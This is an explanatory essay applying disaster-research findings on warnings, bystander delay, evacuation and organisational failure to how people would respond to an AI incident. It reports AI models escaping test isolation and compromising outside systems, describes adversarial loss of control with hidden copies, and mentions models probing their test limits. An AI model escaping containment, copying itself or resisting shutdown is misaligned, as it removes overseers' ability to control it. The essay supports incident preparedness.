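# What disaster sociology predicts about human behaviour during an AI incident

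## What disaster researchers study, and what an AI incident is

Disaster sociology is the study of how people and organisations behave before, during and after disasters such as floods, fires, explosions and earthquakes. Researchers ask who notices a danger, whom they consult about it, who leaves, who stays to help and who ends up giving orders. *A Heuristic Approach to Future Disasters and Crises*, by Quarantelli, Lagadec and Boin, dates the field's systematic work to the years after the Second World War and puts the number of case studies and reports in the four figures. There is no comparable record of artificial intelligence (AI) failures, so predictions about what engineers, executives and the public will do when an AI system fails quickly have to rely on research into older events. The reliability of those predictions depends on how researchers obtained their findings and how closely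 an AI incident resembles what they studied.

### Cold War origins

The US military paid for the first sustained studies because it wanted to know how American civilians would react to nuclear or biological attack. According to the encyclopedia entry *Disaster Research*, it supported academic work on peacetime disasters as a substitute for studying such attacks. Expectations of the public were low. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes the physician Frank Fremont-Smith, who thought the country "relatively ripe for a panic reaction." The field's best-known dispute later became whether people in danger do panic.

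Drabek's chapter *Historical Context* describes three university teams that took up the work: one at Oklahoma that studied industrial and natural disasters, one at Maryland that looked for ways to prevent panic and emotional breakdown, and one at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey institute at the University of Chicago. The Chicago team mattered most for what followed. Atomic Skies' blog post *Those Magnificent Men and their Atomic Machines* (2014) describes its routine after a tornado. Interviewers, most of them graduate students in sociology, spent about an hour and a half with each resident. They asked when the resident realised the tornado was coming, whether they heeded any warning, what they did next and how they slept afterwards. Back in Chicago, the team coded the answers onto punch cards.

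One of those graduate students, E. L. Quarantelli, founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 with two other sociologists, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas. It was the first centre in the world for the social study of disasters, and it moved to the University of Delaware in 1985. In the University of Delaware's *A Half Century of Service and Scholarship* (2018), Quarantelli recalls the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and Cuba as the setting of the founding proposal. According to *History And Current Activities Of The Disaster Research Center*, earlier researchers had mostly looked at victims and had paid almost no attention to the fire departments, hospitals and relief agencies that respond. The centre made those organisations its main subject. An AI lab in trouble is also an organisation, so the centre's work bears on it at least as much as the earlier research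 does.

The sponsors' interests shaped the evidence. Cécile Stephanie Stehrenberger, in *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*, shows that researchers in the 1950s picked sudden events, with destruction concentrated in a definite place and time, because they thought these resembled a nuclear strike. They kept to such events even after civilian money arrived. Quarantelli's *Disaster Studies* (1987) likewise traces some of the field's lasting emphases to the narrow practical questions with which it started. The founders also assumed that behaviour in one kind of danger predicts behaviour in another. No nuclear attack on the United States has tested that assumption, and applying their findings to AI requires a similar one.

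### How researchers gather evidence, and where it is weak

The field's characteristic method is the standby team, which Quarantelli (1988) describes in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*. Researchers train in advance, prepare interview guides and travel arrangements, and set off within hours of an event, or before it if they have warning of a hurricane or a rising river. On site they interview residents and officials, observe meetings and operations, and collect organisations' logs, disaster plans and recordings from dispatch rooms. They then check the accounts against one another. Access is easier than outsiders suppose, because people whose routine has stopped often have time to talk and want to.

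Surveys reach more people but collect less detail. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) cites a study by P. G. Wood that used interviews and questionnaires from more than 2,000 people in 952 building fires. Official investigators provide a third kind of material. After the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, for example, the National Fire Protection Association reconstructed what staff and guests had done, room by room. Footage from security cameras and phones now also shows how people moved and when, without relying on anyone's memory.

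All of this has weaknesses, and some matter a good deal for AI. The most obvious is that researchers can interview only survivors. In the supper club fire, 76 percent of surviving patrons reported that staff had helped them get out. But almost all the deaths occurred in one room, the last to get word of the fire, so the true share of guests who got help may well have been lower.

Memory is a second difficulty. Quarantelli defends it on the grounds that disasters are more vivid than ordinary days and that people recount them at least as well as routine events. That is plausible for what people did but less so for how long they took, and delay is one of the things planners most want to know about. The words people choose can also mislead. Auf der Heide cites a fire official at the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing who reported "absolute unrestrained panic" in the building and then complained how hard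 it was to keep people from going in. Most people would not call running into a bombed building panic. Researchers have learned to record actions and distrust labels, but older reports do not always make this possible.

Disaster studies also rarely have controls, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a fire and seldom find two similar groups who faced the same danger with different warnings. Quarantelli conceded in 1988 that the field had produced far more description than analysis. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence what people commonly do in a flood, but they are much less sure what would have happened if the warning, the building or the chain of command had been different.

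Most field studies come from the United States and concern hazards that are local, sudden and easy to see. Stehrenberger argues that the standby team reinforced this focus, because a team built for rapid deployment cannot easily follow an epidemic. Who did the fieldwork also affected which accounts were recorded. Women were scarce in the field until well into the 1990s, and William Anderson, for a long time its only leading Black scholar, reported in 1970 that a researcher's race strongly influenced what interviewees would say.

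Quarantelli suggests that individuals behave in much the same way in disasters across societies, while organisations and governments differ more. The few comparative studies available to him fitted this hypothesis. If it is right, findings about individuals are safer to apply to AI incidents than findings about organisations. But much of what happens in the first hours of a lab failure depends on how a company behaves.

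### Emergencies, disasters and catastrophes

Most definitions in disaster research describe a disaster as a situation in which the demands of a crisis exceed the capacity to meet them. The loss of 50 homes may therefore not qualify in a large city but would be a catastrophe in a small village. A threat that never strikes can also be a disaster by this standard, as when a chemical scare empties a city for several days. An AI shutdown ordered on a false alarm could be disruptive in the same way.

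*Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (Quarantelli, 2000) explains how the three differ. In an everyday emergency, such as a house fire, the usual organisations do their usual work. In a disaster, they must deal quickly with many groups they do not know; more than 340 organisations turned up at one large plant fire in Canada. They also lose some of their freedom to act and work to altered standards (a hospital gives each patient less care so it can treat more of them), and the line between public and private resources blurs. In a catastrophe, responders are among the casualties, their buildings are damaged, local officials cannot do their jobs, most community functions stop at once, and neighbouring towns are in no state to help. Hurricane Hugo was a catastrophe on St. Croix, where it destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes. The 1985 Mexico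 City earthquake was a major disaster but not a catastrophe, since the city lost less than two percent of its housing.

Organisations' behaviour differs more between disasters and catastrophes than individuals' behaviour does. In *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina, Quarantelli writes that people's immediate reactions are remarkably similar in both, and generally good. In a catastrophe, organisations assess problems more slowly, pass on poorer information and find it harder to coordinate.

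### What counts as an AI incident

From here on, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system causes or is about to cause serious harm and people must respond while it is still happening. A responder is anyone working to stop or limit the incident, whether or not that is their job.

The official definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is different. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "hazards". The definition covers copyright infringement during training, which may be serious but does not require anyone to act within the hour. It leaves out the hour before the harm, when a response is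 most useful. The definition suits its purpose of record-keeping. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds 29 reporting criteria on it and expressly offers no guidance on what to do once an incident occurs.

Specialists also do not agree on when an AI failure becomes an emergency. Much of their discussion concerns "loss of control", meaning roughly that people can no longer direct or stop a system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain;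 and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and at worst means human extinction. These degrees do not match the sociologists' categories of emergency, disaster and catastrophe, because Stix and colleagues rank events by severity and by how hard they are to stop, while Quarantelli ranks them by what they do to the capacity to respond. For example, a modest AI failure that disabled a lab's own security team would rank low on Stix's scale and rather high on Quarantelli's.

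It helps to separate three kinds of AI incident, because different people have to respond to each.

- A failure inside a lab falls first to the company's own staff. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under internal test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
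- Harmful behaviour by a deployed service involves customers as well as the developer, as when a coding assistant starts deleting its users' databases.
- An AI-driven attack or fault that takes down infrastructure brings in public authorities and everyone who relies on the service, as when an automated attack cuts power to a region.

An incident can move from one kind to another. The July 2026 case began inside a lab and reached another company.

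### Five features for comparing an AI incident with a fire or flood

Disaster researchers once sorted events by physical cause, with floods in one group and explosions in another, but most have stopped doing this. Quarantelli noted in 1988 that a flash flood from a broken dam may have more in common with a tornado than with a slowly rising river, because speed and warning are what matter to the people in its path. Classifying events by features like these also lets us compare an AI incident with earlier disasters. Five features matter most, and later sections use them to judge how far each finding applies to AI incidents.

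The first difference between an AI incident and many other disasters is how visible the danger is. A family can see a forest fire from the window. According to Quarantelli, people usually accept a threat only after others confirm it, but direct perception is an exception. Engineers see an AI failure through logs and alerts, and the public may see only a website that has stopped working. The closest older cases are chemical and radiological accidents, where the hazard is also invisible. Auf der Heide reports that people facing these hazards occasionally assume the worst when a warning is vague, whereas in most disasters they play a vague warning down.

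AI incidents vary widely in speed. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to make decisions. In those cases, research on human response applies mainly to the aftermath and to the preparations, such as who set the automatic cut-offs and at what level. If a system moves through a network over hours or days, people have time for the hesitation, consultation and improvisation that disaster researchers describe.

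The comparison looks weakest on location. In 1961 Charles Fritz, who had led the Chicago field teams, defined a disaster as an event concentrated in time and space. An AI model can run in several data centres and act on machines in other countries, so there may be no site for people to leave or for helpers to go to. The staff who respond to an AI incident are usually in no physical danger. Much evacuation research concerns people trying to save their own lives, while an engineer who hesitates to stop a model is weighing lost work, a colleague's annoyance and the embarrassment of a false alarm. Infrastructure failures are an exception because they affect particular places, such as a hospital that loses power.

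Some AI systems might adapt to efforts to stop them, which a flood cannot do. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which ends once responders break the connections that sustain it, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system works against the response and may leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The nearest older parallels to the adversarial kind are riots, terrorist attacks and hostage-takings, where people watch the response and adjust to it. Disaster researchers disagree about whether such conflicts belong in their field, and Quarantelli discussed them separately. The field's standard findings are more reliable for accidents.

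Finally, responders may depend on the system that is failing. Engineers who use an AI model to read logs and write repairs lose that help when they shut it down, and if they leave it running they have to decide whether to trust its output. Disaster researchers have seen a version of this in catastrophes, where police stations and hospitals are flooded along with everything else. The response to an AI incident can also disable what responders need. Gruetzemacher's measures for containing a runaway system include shutting down networks and, in the most severe class, electric power, and the people giving those orders would need both to reach one another.

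## Why people and organisations are slow to act on a warning

Somebody has to conclude that something is wrong before anyone stops a model or disconnects a network. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that this takes longer than planners allow for. The delay comes mostly from people trying to find out what is going on, and seldom from fear or paralysis. Seeking more information is usually sensible, so it is hard to train people out of it.

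### From cue to action

A person who meets a danger goes through roughly five steps. They notice a cue, such as a bang, a smell or an odd line in a log. They interpret it, check their interpretation with other people, decide what to do, and do it. The steps overlap, and people often go back a step. For example, someone who has started down the stairs may turn round when they hear that the fire is in another building. *Model Building* (Kuligowski, 2015) simplifies the process for computer simulations of evacuations. Each simulated office worker is in a "normal", "investigating" or "evacuating" state, depending on how much risk they perceive.

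Much of the delay begins when people read signs of danger as something ordinary, a tendency called normalcy bias. NIST, the US standards institute, collected several examples for its 2005 report on the evacuation of the World Trade Center. One worker in the north tower was faxing documents when the plane struck. The fax failed to go through, and the worker, who remembered hearing that the building was safe, tried to send it again. Another, high in the south tower, heard there was a fire next door and packed a bag, planning to go to the gym and then return to the office.

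"Normalcy bias" describes what these people did without explaining it, and the word "bias" is a little unfair. Most strange noises in an office building are harmless, so someone who assumes the next one is harmless too will nearly always be right. The assumption is dangerous only in rare cases, such as when a plane has hit the building.

People sometimes assume the worst about invisible hazards such as radiation leaks, which hardly anyone encounters in everyday life. This tendency probably will not help much inside a lab, because on-call staff see strange logs every week and know many innocent explanations for them.

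Milling is when people look around, talk and seek confirmation from others before they act. It is central to the emergent norm theory that the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian set out in *Collective Behavior* (1957). They argued that people in an unfamiliar situation lack a rule for how to behave and work one out together, whereas earlier writers had thought that emotion spreads through a crowd like an infection. Somebody suggests what is happening and what to do, others take up the suggestion or let it drop, and one version gradually becomes accepted. That version then works as a norm, and people feel awkward about departing from it.

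Accounts from the towers fit this. On one floor in the sixties of the north tower, a secretary asked, "Aren't we supposed to wait for an announcement?" while others stood about discussing what to do. On another floor, the treasurer told everyone to get out, and they went. Kuligowski, in *Terror Defeated*, analysed 245 face-to-face interviews with survivors to find out what they did before leaving and why. Kuligowski (2012), in *Theory Building*, reports that occupants consistently developed new norms from the meaning they gave the situation, which depended on physical cues and on their training, experience and social roles. Such interviews are good evidence that milling happens, but weaker evidence on whether a given group would have left sooner without it, because nobody can observe what the same group would have done otherwise.

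Milling can shorten or lengthen a delay, depending on which interpretation of the warning the group accepts. It is most dangerous when everyone in the group is waiting for someone else to look worried.

### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley created that situation in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male Columbia University students to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, smoke began to enter through a small wall vent. The experimenters watched through one-way glass and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes, by which time it was thick enough to obscure vision.

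Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75 percent) went to report the smoke, typically within two minutes of noticing it. Ten others each sat with two confederates whom the experimenters had told to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups (38 percent).

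If each student in a group of three had behaved as the solitary students did, about 98 percent of the groups should have reported the smoke, because the chance that none of the three would report it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent.

The students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Groups were also slower to notice the smoke, perhaps because it is rude to stare around a room full of strangers. Students on their own usually noticed it within five seconds, while the first person to notice in a group typically took about 20.

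Psychologists distinguish two ways in which the presence of other people can stop someone from acting. In pluralistic ignorance, each person hides their own uncertainty, sees that everyone else looks calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. In diffusion of responsibility, people recognise the emergency but assume that somebody else will deal with it. The smoke experiment mainly demonstrates pluralistic ignorance. Putting a named engineer on call at a lab addresses diffusion of responsibility but does little about pluralistic ignorance. The engineer may still ask in a group chat whether an alert looks strange, get two relaxed replies and decide not to investigate.

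The experiment was small, with 58 participants, all male students and mostly strangers to one another. They also knew they were at a university, which was unlikely to let them be hurt in a fire. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and still found that the presence of others reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. But the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when helping carried a physical risk, and when the bystanders knew one another.

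In one of Fischer's own experiments, having company made people much less likely to help when the danger was low, but made little difference when it was high. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2019 study, led by Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard, of security footage from 219 street disputes in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. Bystanders stepped in almost every time, and someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

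I do not think these findings contradict the smoke experiment. A street fight is easy to recognise, so a second bystander is mostly useful as help. An alert about an AI system is ambiguous, much like smoke from a vent, and it threatens nobody in the room. Those are the conditions in which other people's calm most discourages action. But lab staff are colleagues rather than strangers, and Fischer's results suggest that this helps. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with engineers and an AI alert, so how these influences balance out is unknown.

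### How long people waited at the World Trade Center

The best data on delay in a real emergency come from the evacuation of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Hijacked planes struck the north tower at 8:46 a.m. and the south tower at 9:03. The south tower collapsed 56 minutes after it was hit, and the north tower 102 minutes after. NIST interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, 440 from the north tower and 363 from the south, chosen at random from lists of people with badges for the buildings. It also conducted more than 225 face-to-face interviews and six focus groups.

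NIST measured the time from a person's first awareness that something was wrong until they left their floor. This is close to what fire engineers call pre-movement delay, the time between an alarm and when a person starts to leave. In the north tower of the World Trade Center, the median was three minutes for people up to the 76th floor and five minutes for those on floors 77 to 91, just below the impact. The most common answer was a minute or less, but some people took more than half an hour, which raised the averages to between five and seven and a half minutes.

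Before leaving, 70 percent of the north tower survivors talked to others and 46 percent gathered their belongings. Thirty percent helped someone, 23 percent went looking for people, 6 percent shut down their computers, and 3 percent carried on working. More than a quarter sought information, and 43 percent of them could not find what they wanted. Most wanted an explanation, with 81 percent trying to learn what had happened and only 17 percent looking for instructions to leave.

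The fire alarm had little effect. About 14 percent of the north tower survivors noticed alarms before leaving, but fewer than 1 percent gave an alarm as their main reason for leaving. Far more people cited the building's movement, a feeling of danger, or being told to leave.

NIST also built a statistical model of what led to longer delays. It explained about half of the variation in delay in each tower. In the main sequence, physical signs of trouble and a higher starting floor led people to seek information, which led them to prepare to leave, and the preparations took time. NIST acknowledges that the preparation step is close to true by definition. More surprisingly, people who saw signs of trouble such as smoke and collapsed walls started to leave later, because they had more to find out, more injured colleagues to help and sometimes a blocked door to clear. People on high floors also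 waited longer in the raw figures, but once the model allowed for the other factors, height made them leave sooner.

In this model, perceived risk affected delay only indirectly, through what people did once they were frightened. In Kuligowski's simulation model, by contrast, perceived risk is the key factor in when people decide to leave. Both could be right if fear determines when a person starts investigating, and the investigation determines when they leave. The interviews cannot really settle this, because survivors were reporting their fears and the timing of their actions some years later.

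The sample also underrepresents people who were slow to leave the upper floors of the south tower, because most of those who delayed past 9:03 died. NIST warns of this and leaves those floors out of its comparisons.

Building management was slower than the occupants. In the lobby of the north tower, the deputy fire safety director at first told the affected floors that staff were investigating an alarm and asked people to stand by. Management took up to ten minutes to establish that many floors were involved and to order everyone out over the loudspeakers, and by then more than half of the survivors had left their floors. Hardly any of those still inside could have heard the order, because the impact had apparently wrecked the communications equipment on the 22nd floor. In the south tower, management announced at 9:00 that the building was secure and asked people to return to their offices.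 At 9:02 it announced that they could leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. The plane struck within a minute. By then around 90 percent of the survivors had already started to leave, either ignoring the official view or before hearing it.

The delay among ordinary office workers was fairly short, and many of them acted correctly on their own judgement while the people in charge were still working out what had happened. That is encouraging for evacuating a building, where each person can walk out, but few people at an AI company can shut down a model on their own judgement.

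### Time available and time required

Fire engineers have a simple way to judge whether a delay matters. They estimate the available escape time, which runs from the start of the fire until conditions become unsurvivable, and compare it with the required escape time:

required escape time = detection + alarm + pre-movement delay + movement

Nearly everyone gets out if the time available exceeds the time needed by a decent margin, but people die if it falls short. The same delay before people start moving can therefore be harmless in one place and fatal in another. In the south tower, five minutes of hesitation did little harm to people on the lower floors, who had more than an hour from the first impact. People on the top floors turned out to have 16 minutes. About three quarters of those who had been above the 78th floor got below the impact zone in that time.

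In tall buildings, movement usually takes up most of the evacuation time. Half the survivors from the middle floors of the World Trade Center's south tower needed 35 minutes or more to get out, although their median delay before starting to leave was only five minutes. NIST calculated that even an undamaged tower with 8,800 people inside would have taken at least 52 to 71 minutes to empty. If the towers had been full, with 19,800 people in each, about 14,000 people would not have got out.

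We can write the same comparison for an AI incident:

required response time = detection + recognition + authorisation + shutdown

The response succeeds if this total is shorter than the time to harm. The terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Fire | AI incident | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and alarm | Detection | A monitor flags odd behaviour and someone on call sees the alert |
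| Pre-movement delay, while people work out what is happening | Recognition | Staff rule out a bug, a planned test or a colleague's experiment |
| Pre-movement delay, while people decide whether to go | Authorisation | Staff find someone with the power to stop the system and persuade them |
| Movement | Shutdown | Staff stop processes, revoke credentials and look for copies |

The proportions are likely to be very different in many AI incidents, because stopping a program can take seconds, leaving recognition and authorisation to take up nearly all of the response time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes 5 minutes, recognition 40, authorisation 30 and shutdown 5, and that serious harm begins after 60 minutes. The response takes 80 minutes, which is too long. An instant off switch would reduce that only to 75 minutes, while halving the time for recognition and authorisation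 would reduce it to 45, soon enough to prevent the harm. However, shutdown could take by far the longest if the system resists or has left copies of itself elsewhere.

Long delays by individuals also matter more in a lab than they did in the World Trade Center. One person who took half an hour to leave the towers did not hold up everyone else, but in a lab each person more often has to wait for the one before, so one slow person can delay the whole response. Most delays in the towers were short, but a few were extremely long. If delays in a lab are similar, planning around the typical response time will make the lab seem safer than it is, and it would be wiser to ask how long the slowest tenth of responses take.

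If any one of several engineers could stop the system, the response would depend on the fastest person to act instead of on everyone in the chain. The smoke experiment is a reason not to count on all of the huge improvement this offers in theory, because the 98 percent figure assumed that people decide independently, and the people in the experiment didn't.

The comparison with fire is limited because fire engineers can estimate how quickly smoke will fill a corridor, but nobody can estimate with much confidence how quickly a misbehaving AI system will cause harm. The harm may also build up gradually, with no clear moment at which it becomes too late to act.

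### How warnings fade inside organisations

People can also fail to recognise a danger long before anyone issues an alert. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents. He found that disasters usually had an incubation period, often lasting years, in which warning signs accumulated and people missed them or explained them away. The signs did not fit what the organisation believed about its own risks. People were often focused on a more familiar hazard, the relevant facts were scattered among people who did not talk to each other, and staff tended to dismiss outsiders' complaints as ill-informed.

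One of his main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger of tipping coal slurry above the school. The coal industry focused mainly on safety underground and had no proper policy for the heaps.

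Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how people inside an organisation get used to a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. As early as 1981, engineers had found that gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still hold, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Further erosion was then within their experience, and they extended the limits of what was acceptable as it got worse. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

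Vaughan argues that the people who approved the Challenger launch mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The usual interpretation is that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The presidential commission on the accident emphasised that pressure, and Vaughan accepts that it existed. A company can look for managers who break rules and stop them, but if Vaughan is right, conscientious people can hold every required review and still approve something a little worse each time. An AI lab could do the same with a model that probes the limits of its test environment, if staff document each case, find that no harm resulted, and treat the next one as known behaviour.

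The same accident shows how a warning can weaken as it moves up an organisation. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The commission found that the senior officials who made the final decision to launch never learned that the engineers had objected. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

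Warnings can weaken as they move up an organisation even when nobody lies. Each level of management has less time than the one below, so people summarise, and they tend to cut doubts and odd details first. People also dislike bringing their boss a problem without a solution, so by the time a problem reaches a senior meeting, it usually comes with a reason for thinking it is under control. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work itself hides information.

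Warnings also weaken when the evidence is split between teams. A security team may see unusual network traffic while a research team sees a model doing suspiciously well on a test. Each observation has an ordinary explanation, and only someone who knew about both would worry. Warnings can also lose urgency when one team passes them to another, and even small losses add up. If a warning has an 80 percent chance of keeping its urgency at each of four handovers, it has about a 41 percent chance of keeping it through all four.

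NASA's later history suggests that knowing about the problem is not enough to prevent it. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance issue. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit but did not get them. The investigators drew explicit parallels with Challenger.

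Turner and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which weakens their evidence. An investigator who knows the outcome can usually find a memo that should have caused alarm. We lack a comparable record of organisations that had similar memos and no disaster, though there must be many. The research is therefore much better evidence that serious failures usually have precursors than that precursors usually lead to serious failures. It is also little help in estimating how long an incubation period would last at an AI lab, where a model can go from first test to wide use within months. One short example is the period between May and July 2026, when OpenAI's staff missed signals.

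### False alarms

An obvious way to counter this slowness is to give more warnings and take each one more seriously. The usual objection is that people stop listening after repeated false alarms. Most warnings of rare events are false, including about three quarters of US tornado warnings in one recent five-year period.

In any search for something rare, most alerts can be false even when the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 AI tasks a day and one of them is truly dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. On a typical day it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an engineer who assumes that a randomly chosen alert is false will be right 99 percent of the time. Engineers would therefore learn to ignore the alerts, even though the monitor is very good.

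It may still be right to act on such an alert. If it has a 1 percent chance of being real, pausing the task is worthwhile whenever a real incident would do more than about 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. A serious incident could easily do thousands of times as much. But the engineer bears much of the harm from a needless pause, while other people would bear most of the harm from a real incident. A pause-by-default rule is meant to correct for this by requiring staff to pause suspect activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false.

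It is hard to establish whether false alarms make people less responsive to warnings. The clearest evidence that they do comes from Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill between 12 and 29 percent more people and injure between 14 and 32 percent more, other things being equal. False alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

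This is a large effect, and it held up when Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But they observed deaths and injuries, and had to infer that people had ignored warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that their data did not capture.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found no cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether people took protective action. Residents did not know their county's actual ratio, and those who believed it was high were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Other survey research has found that people in counties with higher actual ratios do respond less, although they too misjudge the ratio. What people say in surveys that they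 do in a tornado may also differ from what they actually do. I think that there is probably a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, that its size is very uncertain, and that it does not depend on people keeping a careful count of false alarms.

On-call engineers are probably slower to act on warnings than residents of tornado-prone counties, because they get far more of them. A household may get a few tornado warnings a year, while an engineer can get dozens of alerts in a shift. Hospitals are a closer comparison. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, so the figures are not error rates, but they show that dismissing alerts becomes routine.

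Engineers have a similar problem, which they call alert fatigue. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) warns that people who get too many alerts start to second-guess, skim or ignore them, and recommends that an on-call engineer handle no more than about two incidents in a 12-hour shift. One example of a missed warning is the theft of 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target in 2013. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, security software detected the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alert to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted in time. Target later said its team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Most of the evidence on alert fatigue among engineers comes from practitioners' experience and cases like this, and I know of no study of engineers comparable to the tornado research.

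### What to expect of lab staff

Lab staff will probably take the first sign of an AI incident for a bug, a faulty test or somebody's experiment. They will look for more information and ask colleagues before they stop anything, and they will wait longer if those colleagues seem relaxed. A more alarming sign may not shorten the delay much, because it gives people more to investigate. Getting permission for a shutdown will often take longer than the shutdown itself. Afterwards, investigators will usually find earlier warnings that staff recorded and then explained away.

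There is strong evidence that people interpret and check a warning before they act on it. It comes from fires, floods, a large random sample of World Trade Center survivors and laboratory experiments, and nothing distinctive about AI incidents gives a good reason to expect the opposite. Staff should be more likely to hesitate because the threat is invisible and because they are in no physical danger. The main reason to expect less hesitation is that on-call staff are trained to respond and know that it is their job, but I expect this to reduce the delay without removing it. Two thirds of the people who escaped from the towers had taken part in a fire drill in the previous year, and most of them still stopped to talk before leaving.

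There is moderate evidence that organisations overlook early warnings. The case studies are detailed and consistent, but almost all of them are of organisations that failed. The evidence on false alarms is moderate at best, because the tornado studies conflict and good data on engineers are lacking.

There is almost no basis for predicting how long the delay will last. The delay of three to five minutes at the World Trade Center followed an impact that people felt throughout the building, and a log entry is far easier to ignore. I would guess that a lab will more often take hours than minutes to recognise an incident when the first signs are ambiguous. Labs could check this better than disaster researchers can, because their systems record to the second when an alert appeared, when someone opened it and when someone acted.

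## Who takes charge when an emergency outruns the plan

Once people accept that something is wrong, somebody has to start giving instructions. Most emergency plans name that person, but the person may be asleep, or the plan may not mention the problem. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, reports only a partial correlation between planning for disasters and managing them well. Some plans are bad, and even a good one can settle only the general approach, because people have to work out the tactics once they know what has happened.

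### Old and new tasks, old and new structures

In the 1960s Dynes and Quarantelli sorted the groups that respond to disasters into four types, based on whether a group is doing its usual work and whether it has its usual structure.

| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual structure | Established: firefighters putting out fires | Extending: a building firm whose crews clear rubble |
| New structure | Expanding: a Red Cross chapter that takes on hundreds of volunteers to run shelters | Emergent: neighbours who organise a search for missing people |

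At an AI lab, the security team is an established group while it does routine work such as tracing an intruder or revoking passwords. If it borrows 40 engineers from other departments, it becomes an expanding group, and its managers have to direct people who do not know its tools or habits. A research team that drops its experiments to find out why a model misbehaved is an extending group, since it has the same members and the same boss but an unfamiliar job. Executives are usually an extending group too. They know how to run a company, but few have ever shut down a product that customers rely on or told a government that a model has broken out of a test. Volunteers from different teams who gather in a chat channel, perhaps with a few outside researchers, are an emergent group.

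The typology helps predict where disputes will occur. According to Quarantelli, organisations seldom argue over familiar tasks such as fighting fires or repairing telephones. They argue over new tasks, and over old ones when an outsider arrives to do them, such as when local police and soldiers from elsewhere both try to control the roadblocks. A lab should therefore have little trouble deciding who resets passwords, but it may have much more trouble deciding who checks whether the code a suspect model wrote over several months is safe to keep, because no department has that job.

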